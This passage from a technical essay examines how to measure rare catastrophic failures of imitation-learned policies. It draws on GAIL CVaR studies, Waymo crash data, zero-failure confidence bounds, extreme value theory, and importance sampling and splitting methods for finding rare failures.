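Santara and colleagues used neural networks as experts, so they could run them as often as they liked. Ho and Ermon had trained these networks by reinforcement learning and released them publicly. The five tasks, all run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, were Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Walker (also two-legged) and Humanoid. GAIL learned from 240 expert runs on Humanoid, 18 on Reacher and 25 on each of the other three.

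The published histograms show 250 runs per policy. For Hopper and Humanoid, they cover both the expert and the GAIL policy, and the GAIL policies have the heavier high-cost tails. For Reacher, they cover only the GAIL policy. The enlarged views of the tails begin two standard deviations above the mean cost. In a normal distribution, only about six of 250 runs would lie beyond that point, so the tails may consist of very few runs.

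For VaR and CVaR, Santara and colleagues used only 50 runs per policy. These are their figures for the worst tenth, where lower is better:

| Task | VaR, expert | VaR, GAIL | CVaR, expert | CVaR, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −4,591 | −1,299 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −2,675 | −1,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,357 | −2,221 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −2,311 | −3,359 |
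| Reacher | 5.9 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 13.3 |

GAIL's CVaR is worse than the expert's on four tasks, and the gap is very large on Humanoid. But GAIL's poor runs on Humanoid weren't especially rare. About one in ten GAIL runs earned a reward of 2,641 or less, while about nine in ten expert runs earned at least 9,840. This is strong evidence that GAIL's policy is unreliable, but we can't infer much from it about failures that happen once in 10,000 runs.

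On Walker, the expert had a worse tail than the learned policy. Each CVaR averages about five runs, so the gap of 1,049 between them amounts to about 5,240 in total. An ordinary run of the Walker expert earns at least 5,400. If one of the expert's worst runs was an early fall that earned almost nothing, one fewer fall would have eliminated the difference.

The same table shows how filtering demonstrations could affect the comparison. If someone had discarded the Walker expert's five worst runs beforehand, the costs of the remaining runs and their CVaR would all be about −5,403 or less. GAIL's −3,359 would then look much worse than the expert's tail instead of better.

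Santara and colleagues plot the mean cost during training but give no table of final means, so a reader can't subtract the mean from CVaR to judge how much of each gap is a shift of all the costs. On HalfCheetah, the worst tenth of GAIL's runs begins at a cost 743 above the expert's, about two-thirds of the CVaR gap of 1,136, so that gap could be largely a shift. Reacher's histogram has no heavy tail, so the evidence for a worse tail in particular comes mostly from the Hopper and Humanoid histograms.

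They also express each gap as a percentage of the expert's CVaR, which makes GAIL 50% worse on Hopper. This percentage depends on where the cost scale has its zero. If the task added 2,000 to the cost of every run, neither the robot's behavior nor the gap itself would change, but the percentage would rise to 197%.

The paper doesn't give the number of GAIL policies trained for each task. If there was only one per task, the results may partly reflect the peculiarities of those five networks.

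### A reply with noisier tasks

Lacotte and colleagues didn't see such poor results with the same GAIL code, and this didn't surprise them. In the original MuJoCo tasks, the body always responds the same way to the same action, so in their view only the policy's random choices make runs differ.

That argument seems too strong, because the standard versions of these tasks also vary the starting pose slightly, and small differences can grow over hundreds of steps. The 2017 figures for the experts also suggest that it is too strong. Walker is one of these deterministic tasks, yet the expert's worst five runs scored less than half as much as its ordinary runs.

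The two groups' experiments also differed in setup, not only by chance. Lacotte and colleagues trained on 100 expert runs, four times as many as Santara and colleagues used for Hopper and Walker. They also appear to have used smaller networks, with 32 units per layer instead of 100. Their tables cover only tasks with added noise, so readers can't check how GAIL did on the original tasks.

They added the noise in two ways. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Pendulum, where a motor swings up a weight, they randomly changed the force of some actions. For example, a push to the left in CartPole had a 20% chance of getting a random strength between zero and eight times normal. In Hopper and Walker, they left the movement unchanged and multiplied the cost of each step by a random number, which tended to be larger in situations the expert rarely visited.

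Their design was far larger than the one from 2017. They trained each method from ten random seeds, took the last 100 policies from each training run, and tested every policy on 300 runs. That makes 300,000 runs per method and task. They looked at the worst 30% of runs, so each policy's CVaR rests on 90 runs instead of five. Averaged over all these policies, GAIL compares with the expert as follows:

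| Task | How much worse GAIL's mean is | How much worse GAIL's CVaR is | CVaR minus mean, expert | CVaR minus mean, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 37 | 185 | 39 | 187 |
| Pendulum | 745 | 1,094 | 239 | 588 |
| Hopper | 668 | 677 | 506 | 515 |
| Walker | 1,109 | 1,099 | 1,211 | 1,201 |

On CartPole, GAIL's gap to the expert is much smaller on average than in its worst runs, so its tail is worse than the expert's. On Hopper and Walker, the two gaps are almost equal, as they would be if costs had risen uniformly across runs. Pendulum is harder to interpret because no method came close to the expert. GAIL's failures there were common, since the worst 30% of its runs start at a cost of 1,485 and average only 1,495.

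The reply's published results support part of the claim it disputes. GAIL's worst runs had higher costs than the expert's on all four tasks, and comparing average costs would have missed most of this excess on CartPole.

The Hopper result doesn't rule out a worse tail either. Suppose the worst tenth of GAIL's runs each cost an extra 900 on top of the general shift. Its CVaR for the worst 30% would rise by 300 and its mean by 90, so the difference between them would grow by 210. The published margins of error are about as large, at 191 for the mean and 231 for CVaR.

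Hopper's noise is also an odd model of danger, because it gives unfamiliar situations higher average rewards as well as more variable ones. The cost of a step is usually negative because the robot earns a reward for moving forward, and the noise multiplies that reward. By the published formula, the average multiplier is 1.7 for a situation that accounts for one-fifteenth of the expert's steps and 2.7 for one that accounts for only 1%. If the random number is new at each step, most of the noise cancels out over a full run of 1,000 steps, leaving a spread of only about 2% of the total. Most of the bad runs on Hopper probably came from the robot's movement, as they did in 2017.

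The same experiments show that the choice of checkpoints can hide much of the gap between GAIL's CVaR and the expert's. When Lacotte and colleagues averaged only the best ten of the last 100 policies, the gap fell from 185 to 36 on CartPole and from 677 to 229 on Hopper.

### Automated cars and the average driver

Driverless taxis allow a comparison on a much larger scale, although with a different kind of expert. In September 2026, the American company Waymo published an analysis of its driverless taxis' crashes in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area through the end of June. The taxis had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares them with police records of all human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most and leaving out freeways.

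| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages and differences. The rates include every crash, regardless of fault. Here the advantage is largest for the most serious outcome, the opposite of what people fear from imitation learning.

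Waymo did the calculations itself, but it has published the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also did an independent study of about 80 million kilometers (50 million miles). It found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, a Czech news report from Auto.cz. Waymo's figure for human injury crashes includes an allowance for the 32% that are not reported to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction Waymo reports would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for serious crashes.

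These results provide little evidence about imitation, though. The GAIL policies in the robot studies learned only from an expert's runs and their own attempts to match them, but Waymo's safety data don't show how much of its driving software was learned by copying people. The crash rates also measure the whole service, in which a car can request information from a remote worker in a confusing situation. The sensors, speed limits and remote workers may contribute as much to a low crash rate as anything the software learned from demonstrations.

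The average driver also differs from the demonstrators, because the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whom no company would choose as teachers. Suppose the demonstrators would have a serious crash only once in 200 million miles. Waymo's rate of three serious crashes in 271 million miles would then be about twice theirs, even though it is 95% below the average driver's. The average driver is a sensible benchmark for whether the taxis make the streets safer, but not for whether a learned policy has a worse tail than its expert.

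Waymo acknowledges that other benchmarks would be useful. In some of its research, it compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. But no one knows how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. An insurance study of 25 million miles included a stricter benchmark, drivers of recent car models. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the choice of benchmark made little difference in that study.

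The totals also combine different kinds of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. It had nine head-on crashes that opened an airbag, compared with 13, a difference too small to rule out chance. A policy could be more dangerous than its expert in one rare type of crash and still have a very low total.

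Many of the rear-end crashes were probably not the taxi's fault. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the taxi made a mistake, it was nearly always being too cautious.

The comparison would leave out one of those mistakes. After a routing error, a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. An SUV tried to go around it and struck a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police records of human crashes list only the vehicles involved in a collision. That treats both sides equally, but it omits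 harm that a car causes without being hit, and a clone might cause more of that harm than its expert.

The figures also pool years of software releases, much as a robot study might pool checkpoints, so a new fault in last month's release would barely change an average over 271 million miles. The overall record looks steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on crash types, cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the latest 82%.

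Deaths are the most important outcome, but there are too few to compare. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, apparently none of them the Waymo's fault. One happened in Dallas in August, outside both the area and the period of the comparison, so at most two can be in the data.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, we would expect three or four deaths in 271 million miles. The national figure isn't a fair benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo also says that it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Even if its cars matched the national death rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of two or fewer deaths over that distance.

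## Estimating the tail from a limited number of runs

After 271 million miles, Waymo still can't compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers, and a robotics laboratory has far less evidence. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that researchers commonly judge robot policies on fewer than 50 runs. Fifty runs support definite but weak statements about the tail, and the simplest of these need only a count of catastrophic runs.

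### Runs without a failure

Suppose each run is catastrophic with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N runs all go well is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Fifty runs without a failure give an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate, because a policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of that result. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be 5%, since a policy with that rate still gets through fifty runs without a failure 7.7% of the time.

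Solving the formula for N gives the number of clean runs an evaluator needs. The last column is for one vial robot that makes 100 trips a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 36,500 | about 109,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 36.5 million | about 109 million | 3,000 years |

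The last two rows give the limits that allow one broken vial a year from a single robot and across a fleet of 1,000. The fleet could make its 109 million trips in three years, but it would be carrying vials at full scale before anyone had shown it was safe enough.

A good policy can easily fail such a test. If the clone broke one vial in 20,000 trips, its breakage rate would be half the limit of one in 10,000, but it would have only a 22% chance of making 30,000 trips without a breakage. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true breakage rate of about one in 134,000.

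The limit rises to about 4.7/N after one failure, 6.3/N after two and 10.5/N after five. One breakage in 30,000 trips therefore gives a limit of about one in 6,300. The evaluator can continue testing after a breakage only if the plan allowed for that from the start.

### Eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot by imitation and tested it on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the body. On all eight, the robot successfully clipped and cut the attached tubes, which is only part of a gallbladder removal.

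One of the robot's two networks turns camera images into an instruction in words, such as moving the left gripper closer, and the other turns the instruction into movements. According to the project page for *SRT-H*, the team collected about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 other gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. Ordinary demonstrations usually lack such recoveries.

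They seem to have been useful. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. The headline exaggerates the robot's independence, though. DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the robot paused for people to load clips and swap tools.

The robot completed all eight procedures it attempted, which leaves a 95% upper limit of 31% on its failure rate per procedure. Counting steps instead gives a larger sample but doesn't lower this limit. Each procedure had 17 steps, so the robot completed 136 steps without a failure. If steps failed independently, the upper limit on the failure rate per step would be 2.2%. At that rate, 31% of procedures would still fail, because a procedure succeeds only if all 17 steps do.

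Suppose a hospital would accept a serious error in at most one operation in 300. Showing that the robot meets this limit would take about 900 operations without a serious error. Even at one error in 300, the roughly 700,000 gallbladder removals in the US each year would include about 2,300 serious errors. The eight procedures provide no direct evidence about how the robot would handle a living patient, whose bleeding can hide the tissue and whose breathing moves it.

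The team also did a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, in which the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. A small sample is much better suited to this comparison than to detecting rare failures, because every procedure has a duration, while a failure that occurs once in 300 procedures will usually not appear in eight.

### Test miles for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driving in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

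Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes about 3.9 million miles. The distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would reduce the distance for deaths to 64 million miles. A claim that a test "demonstrated" a failure rate should therefore include the confidence level.

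These distances assume a perfect record. Measuring a death rate takes much longer, because the precision depends on the number of deaths. If an evaluator expects x failures, the actual count typically varies by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the rate. A margin of 20% requires 96 failures. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Likewise, measuring the clone's breakage rate to within 20% means letting it break about 96 vials, which takes 96,000 trips.

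Waymo has now driven almost exactly the first of these distances, but its record may include up to two fatal crashes. With two, the upper limit is 6.3 divided by 271 million miles, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is about twice the human figure, although the human figure counts deaths instead of fatal crashes.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing the clone with the expert adds a second source of uncertainty, because both breakage rates are estimates. If both policies make the same number of trips and are equally reliable, each broken vial is equally likely to have come from either one. The evaluator can therefore ignore the trips without breakages and look at how the breakages divide between the policies.

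If each of eight breakages had a 50% chance of being the clone's, the clone would break at least seven of the vials with probability 9/256, or 3.5%. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, we therefore conclude that the clone is worse if it broke at least seven of the eight. At the true rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the clone causes ten out of every eleven breakages on average, so it breaks at least seven of eight with probability 84%.

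The two breakage rates add up to 0.0011 per pair of trips, so the expected total reaches eight breakages at about 7,300 trips for each policy. Because the actual number of breakages varies, a test of this size has about 66% power, meaning a 66% chance of detecting the difference. The figure often given, roughly 80%, treats the expected total as if it were guaranteed. Reaching 80% power takes about 9,200 trips for each policy, which is three months of work for each at 100 trips a day.

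Testing the clone is much easier if good records have already established the expert's rate. In 3,000 trips, a policy that breaks one vial in 10,000 has only a 3.7% chance of breaking two or more, while the clone has an 80% chance. Two breakages are then enough to reject the clone, and the expert doesn't have to make any more trips.

Fifty trips per policy are far too few for the comparison. The test can't find a difference with fewer than five breakages, since even with four, all of them would be the clone's by luck one time in 16. There is a 95% chance that neither policy breaks anything. The result will therefore almost certainly be "no significant difference", whether or not the clone is ten times as dangerous.

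Vincent and colleagues instead recommend calculating a separate limit for each policy, at 97.5% confidence, and declaring one better only if the two ranges don't overlap. They applied this to published results for two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, and RT-2 was better in all three settings. They prefer separate limits because a test of the difference doesn't show whether both policies are good or both are bad.

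That extra information requires more runs. Suppose the clone breaks seven vials in 7,300 trips and the expert breaks one. With standard limits for counts, the clone's rate is at least 3.9 per 10,000 and the expert's is at most 7.6 per 10,000. These ranges overlap, so an evaluator can't distinguish the policies this way, but can with the coin test. The evaluator could reasonably use the coin test to compare the policies and report the separate limits beside it.

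### Bounds on the whole distribution

Counting failures discards the size of each cost, which CVaR depends on. But a CVaR estimate from few runs can be far off. Fifty trips by the vial clone will probably give an estimate of 9 for the worst tenth, far below the true 108.9. If one vial breaks, the estimate jumps to (10,000 + 4 × 9)/5, or about 2,007. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates average out to the true value, but no single test gives an estimate near it.

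Vincent and colleagues bound the entire distribution instead. They use stochastic ordering, which ranks one policy above another only if its probability of exceeding any cost z, P(Z > z), is no larger than the other's. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, such as the vial expert and the clone. The expert is more likely to exceed a cost of 9.5, because all its ordinary trips cost 10, but less likely to exceed 1,000.

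The limit is then the worst distribution, in this ordering, that is still compatible with the recorded runs. The usual way to find it is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, for every cost z at once:

P(Z > z) ≤ (share of recorded runs above z) + ε, with ε = √(ln 20/(2N))

With 50 runs, the inequality gives an ε of 0.173. Vincent and colleagues replace the inequality with the exact distribution of the largest gap between the sample distribution and the true one, using a result from 1951. This gives the smallest ε that achieves the chosen confidence, but that ε is still about 0.170.

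The same ε applies at every cost, including those above the highest observed cost. After fifty runs, the band therefore allows up to 17% of future runs to have arbitrarily high costs. The worst tenth fits inside that 17%, so CVaR has no finite upper limit unless costs are capped. If they are, the upper limit on CVaR is the cap itself, which the evaluator knew before making any runs.

The band narrows slowly as runs are added. Its width falls below 0.1 at about 150 runs, but narrowing it to 0.01 takes 15,000. Suppose the clone breaks 15 vials in 15,000 trips, the number expected from its true rate. With a cap of 10,000, the band gives an upper limit of about 1,108 on the CVaR of the worst tenth, ten times the true value. Applying the limit for counts to the same 15 breakages gives about 163.

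The count gives a tighter bound because it applies to a single cost limit fixed in advance, while the band has to hold at every cost simultaneously. The difference also appears with fifty clean runs, where the count gives an upper bound of 5.8% and the band gives 17%. The band is more useful for questions about the middle of the distribution, or when nobody can agree on the cost limit that defines a catastrophic run.

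Vincent and colleagues checked their limits on five simulated tasks, using diffusion policies and changing the color of an object or the background after training. For each task, they computed 100 limits, each from 40 runs, and compared them with the results of 1,000 separate runs. The limits held 90% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Unadjusted estimates from 40 runs were too optimistic about half the time.

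They also tested a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With another red object on the table, it succeeded in 4 of 50 runs. With objects of other colors, it succeeded in 38 of 50. The lower limit on its success rate was then 64%, so even in this easier setting the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above 36%. Fifty runs can identify a policy that fails often, but they are far too few to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

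For such pass-or-fail results, they use a slightly unusual confidence limit, calculated after adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the limit as tight as possible on average, but two laboratories with identical results can report different limits. For eight successes in eight runs, the upper limit on the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 31%, and it would be exactly zero one time in 20. The method does have 95% confidence, but a regulator would probably prefer the ordinary limit.

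### Extrapolating beyond the worst run

Fifty runs, or even 50,000, may not include anything as bad as the event the evaluator is worried about. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (Junike and Oesting, 2025) notes that if errors vary continuously, the next error has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding the largest of the first N. After fifty runs, that chance is about 2%.

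Extreme value theory tries to estimate how far beyond the record a future run could go. It relies on a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold follow approximately one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. The evaluator can therefore learn about the very worst runs from those that were merely bad:

1. Choose a threshold u, and count the k runs out of N that cost more.
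2. Subtract u from each of those costs and fit the curve to the excesses:

P(Z > u + y, given Z > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

3. Read off the risk measures for any worst share q smaller than k/N:

VaR(q) = u + (σ/ξ)·[(k/(Nq))^ξ − 1]

CVaR(q) = (VaR(q) + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail falls:

- If ξ is negative, costs have a maximum, at u + σ/|ξ|.
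- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. VaR becomes u + σ·ln(k/(Nq)), and CVaR is VaR plus σ.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, so it is heavy in the strict sense. If ξ is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite and the second formula doesn't apply.

A simple method fits the curve using only the mean m and the variance s² of the excesses: ξ = ½·(1 − m²/s²) and σ = m·(1 − ξ). The estimate of ξ is always below one half, so this method can badly understate the risk when the true tail is very heavy.

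Suppose a robot carries living cells, and the cost of a trip is the total shaking they receive. Above 120, the cells die and the trip is catastrophic. The laboratory records 1,000 trips, none of them catastrophic, and wants a rate below one in 36,500. Here are the results for two thresholds on the same data:

| | Threshold 20 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips above the threshold | 100 | 15 |
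| Mean excess | 10 | 12 |
| Variance of the excesses | 125 | 120 |
| Shape ξ | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Scale σ | 9 | 13.2 |
| VaR, q = 0.001 | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| CVaR, q = 0.001 | 88.5 | 80.5 |
| Estimated chance of a cost above 120 | 1 in 17,600 | 1 in 740,000 |

The two fits give similar estimates for the worst thousandth of trips, which lies at the edge of the data, but their estimates for catastrophic trips differ by a factor of 42. The robot fails the laboratory's limit with the lower threshold and passes easily with the higher one. The lower threshold uses more trips, but they may be too ordinary to show the shape of the tail. The higher one is better justified by the theorem but leaves only 15 trips. The standard errors of the two shape estimates are roughly 0.12 and 0.25, too large to determine whether ξ is positive.

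An evaluator should therefore repeat the fit over a range of thresholds and report all the estimates. If they differ as much as these do, it seems best to say that the data can't determine the catastrophe rate.

Even when costs are known to have a cap, estimates of the rarest ones can be unreliable. Junike and Oesting studied the errors of a network that prices financial options. These errors are bounded, so the tail's shape parameter can't be positive, and they designed an estimator that always gives a negative one. They tested it on 100 sets of 100,000 prices each. The estimates were accurate for errors that occur between 0.25% and 0.01% of the time, but unreliable for rarer ones, of which each set contains only about ten. The method smoothed the observed tail well but became unreliable before it got past the largest observed error.

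The fit cannot account for a kind of failure that is missing from the data. In the cell example, the excesses all come from shaking, so the curve describes only how bad shaking can get. If the gripper also opens by mistake on one trip in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trips include no example. The fit can then look excellent at every threshold while missing this failure entirely. The theorem still holds, but it concerns thresholds so high that dropped containers make up the whole tail, and the laboratory has no data there.

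Extreme value theory is better suited to costs that grow gradually, such as a gripper's drift from its path, than to sudden events. Even with drift, the physics can change at some point, for example when a vial in the gripper touches the edge of a rack.

### Extreme value theory in reinforcement learning

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) use the same curve during training. They replace the sample CVaR with the formula above and adjust a neural network to reduce the resulting estimate. They choose the threshold automatically using a series of statistical tests. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program uses the ordinary sample CVaR. They caution that passing these tests doesn't prove that the tail has the assumed shape.

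In their main experiment, the network learns to offset the risk of an option on a stock whose price occasionally jumps, aiming for a low CVaR for the worst thousandth of outcomes. On 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths, it did about as well as a network trained on the sample CVaR, with the same average loss of −1.31. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme thousandth of market outcomes, its average loss was 10.0, compared with 17.5 for the other network.

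This suggests that the fitted curve gives a better training signal when bad outcomes are scarce. But Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the improvement applies to the extreme paths, and overall risk may not fall as much. They also know the simulated market exactly, including its jumps, while researchers training a robot may never have seen its worst failure.

The experiment also shows how much a sample maximum can understate the worst possible loss. For the network trained on the sample CVaR, the largest loss was 50 on the 100,000 ordinary paths and 114 on the 3,000 extreme paths, which took about three million simulated paths to collect.

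Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit the curve to total costs to keep a high quantile of cost below a limit. They set the threshold at the average cost. That leaves plenty of runs for the fit, but the theorem is about high thresholds, so the curve may mostly describe runs slightly worse than average. Because a single extreme run can change the fit substantially, they also reuse runs from earlier versions of the policy, adjusted for the differences between versions. An evaluator who did the same would rely on that adjustment most in the tail, where there is the least data to check it.

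### What breaks the assumption of independent runs

All of these methods treat the runs as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Evaluators can break this assumption without noticing.

Evaluators can easily make the mistake of stopping when the results look good. Suppose a laboratory keeps testing until it has fifty clean runs in a row, then reports only those fifty, with an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate. Even a policy that fails one run in ten will eventually pass this test, after about 1,930 runs on average, while one that fails one run in 50 needs only about 87. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins. Evaluators who want to stop early can use confidence sequences, which are limits designed to stay valid however often someone checks the results.

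Changing conditions are harder to control. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a sunset that alters the light between runs. If the robot's failures depend on the light, a test that ends at noon gives no valid limit for the evening. Runs can also be too similar. Suppose fifty trips consist of ten groups of five, and the trips within a group use the same tray in the same position and always end the same way. The laboratory then has only ten independent results, and if no trip fails, the limit is 26% instead of 5.8%.

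A simulator can produce millions of independent runs, but the limit they give applies to the simulated robot. He and colleagues warn that such tests may underestimate the real risk because the simulated robot and its surroundings differ from the real ones. More simulated runs narrow the statistical margin but don't reduce that difference.

Using the test runs to choose the best checkpoint also invalidates the limit, because that checkpoint's clean record may be due to luck. An engineer who can't test it again on fresh runs can get a valid limit by dividing the allowed 5% error by the number of checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints and fifty runs each, this raises the limit for a clean record from 5.8% to 11.3%.

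## Searching for failures too rare to meet by chance

Testing for rare failures is expensive because nearly every run ends well. If a policy fails with probability p and the evaluator estimates p from the share of N runs that fail, the relative standard error is

√((1 − p)/(N·p))

Estimating a failure rate of one in 1,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes 99,900 runs, of which about 100 fail. A rate of one in 10,000 takes about ten times as many runs. Faster methods deliberately make dangerous runs more common, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

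### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Suppose the vial is wet on 1% of trips, and the vial clone drops 10% of wet vials but never a dry one. That gives its usual failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

Instead of waiting for wet vials, the evaluator can wet half of the test vials. This is importance sampling. Each run gets a weight that corrects for the change:

weight = (probability of the situation in normal use)/(probability in the test)

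A wet vial has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a dry one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs. In 1,900 runs, about 950 vials are wet and the clone drops about 95 of them, so the estimate is 95 × 0.02/1,900 = 0.001, the same as before.

The variance per run is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02² − 0.001² = 0.000019, which is 19 times the square of the failure rate. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes 19/0.1² = 1,900 runs instead of 99,900. The same weights work for CVaR if the evaluator uses a weighted average in the minimization formula.

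### When the test neglects a way to fail

The weighted estimate is correct on average if the test includes every situation that can lead to a failure, but the estimate from a single test can be badly wrong. Suppose the clone also drops 20% of dry vials with loose labels, which turn up on 0.5% of trips. The true failure rate is then 0.002. An evaluator who doesn't know about the labels makes the same 1,900 runs, half of them with wet vials.

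The clone has a 38% chance of dropping none of the dry vials in this test. If it drops none, the estimate is about 0.001 with a standard error of about 0.0001, which is ten standard errors from the true rate. A single dropped dry vial would add 1.98/1,900 to the estimate, roughly doubling it.

Using an even larger share of wet vials makes this worse. If 95% of the test vials are wet, 10% precision seems to take only about 950 runs, but those runs have a 95% chance of missing the label problem entirely. Importance sampling does not speed up the search for failures that nobody suspects. The original 1,900 runs include only as many dry vials as about 960 normal trips.

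### Multilevel splitting

Some failures build up gradually, and the evaluator can then save runs that have started to go wrong and continue them many times. Suppose a vial spills when it tilts by 20 degrees. Multilevel splitting sets intermediate danger levels, here at 5, 10 and 15 degrees:

1. Start 1,000 runs normally, and save the simulator's state whenever a vial first tilts past 5 degrees. Suppose 120 runs get that far.
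2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states. Suppose 90 pass 10 degrees, and save those states.
3. Start 1,000 runs from the new states. Suppose 110 pass 15 degrees.
4. Start 1,000 runs from those. Suppose 80 spill.

The estimated chance of a spill is the product of the four shares:

0.12 × 0.09 × 0.11 × 0.08 ≈ 0.000095, or about one in 10,500

If the stages were independent, the relative standard error would be about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 284,000 complete runs to reach that precision, compared with 4,000 runs here, most of them partial. The real error is larger because runs that restart from the same saved state share a history.

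Splitting needs a simulator that can restore a saved state. Something after the restart must be random, or every run from that state will end the same way. Splitting also needs a measure that rises before the failure, and there is none when a gripper suddenly opens.

### Learning where an agent fails

The evaluator may not know which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. Their hardest test case was a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs, far too rarely for a network to learn from those falls, so they trained the network on records from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell much more often. They did the same for a simulated car that sometimes hit a wall. Both agents were trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation.

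Their program searched for a failure by drawing many starting conditions at random, running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating until the agent failed. It used importance sampling to estimate a failure rate.

| | Plain sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Runs to find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
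| Runs to estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster, because an estimate has to cover every weak spot and a search can stop at the first.

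To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues chose starting conditions in proportion to their normal frequency times the square root of their predicted risk. A start with 100 times the predicted risk of another therefore has its frequency raised only ten times as much, which leaves more runs for starts that look safe. They warn that if the predictor underestimates some risks, a limited test will often give too low a failure rate. They suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

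They also tried repeating the starts that had caused failures in training. This often found failures faster than plain sampling, but for one humanoid it found none because the agent had learned to handle those starts. Subset simulation, a form of splitting, wasn't suitable because they recorded only whether a run failed, which left no intermediate levels.

The predictor also helped to choose between checkpoints. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 finished a plain test without a failure, so the test couldn't rank them. The method with the predictor selected a version that was more than three times as reliable. An engineer could try this with a clone's checkpoints, but only if the early ones fail in similar ways to the final one.

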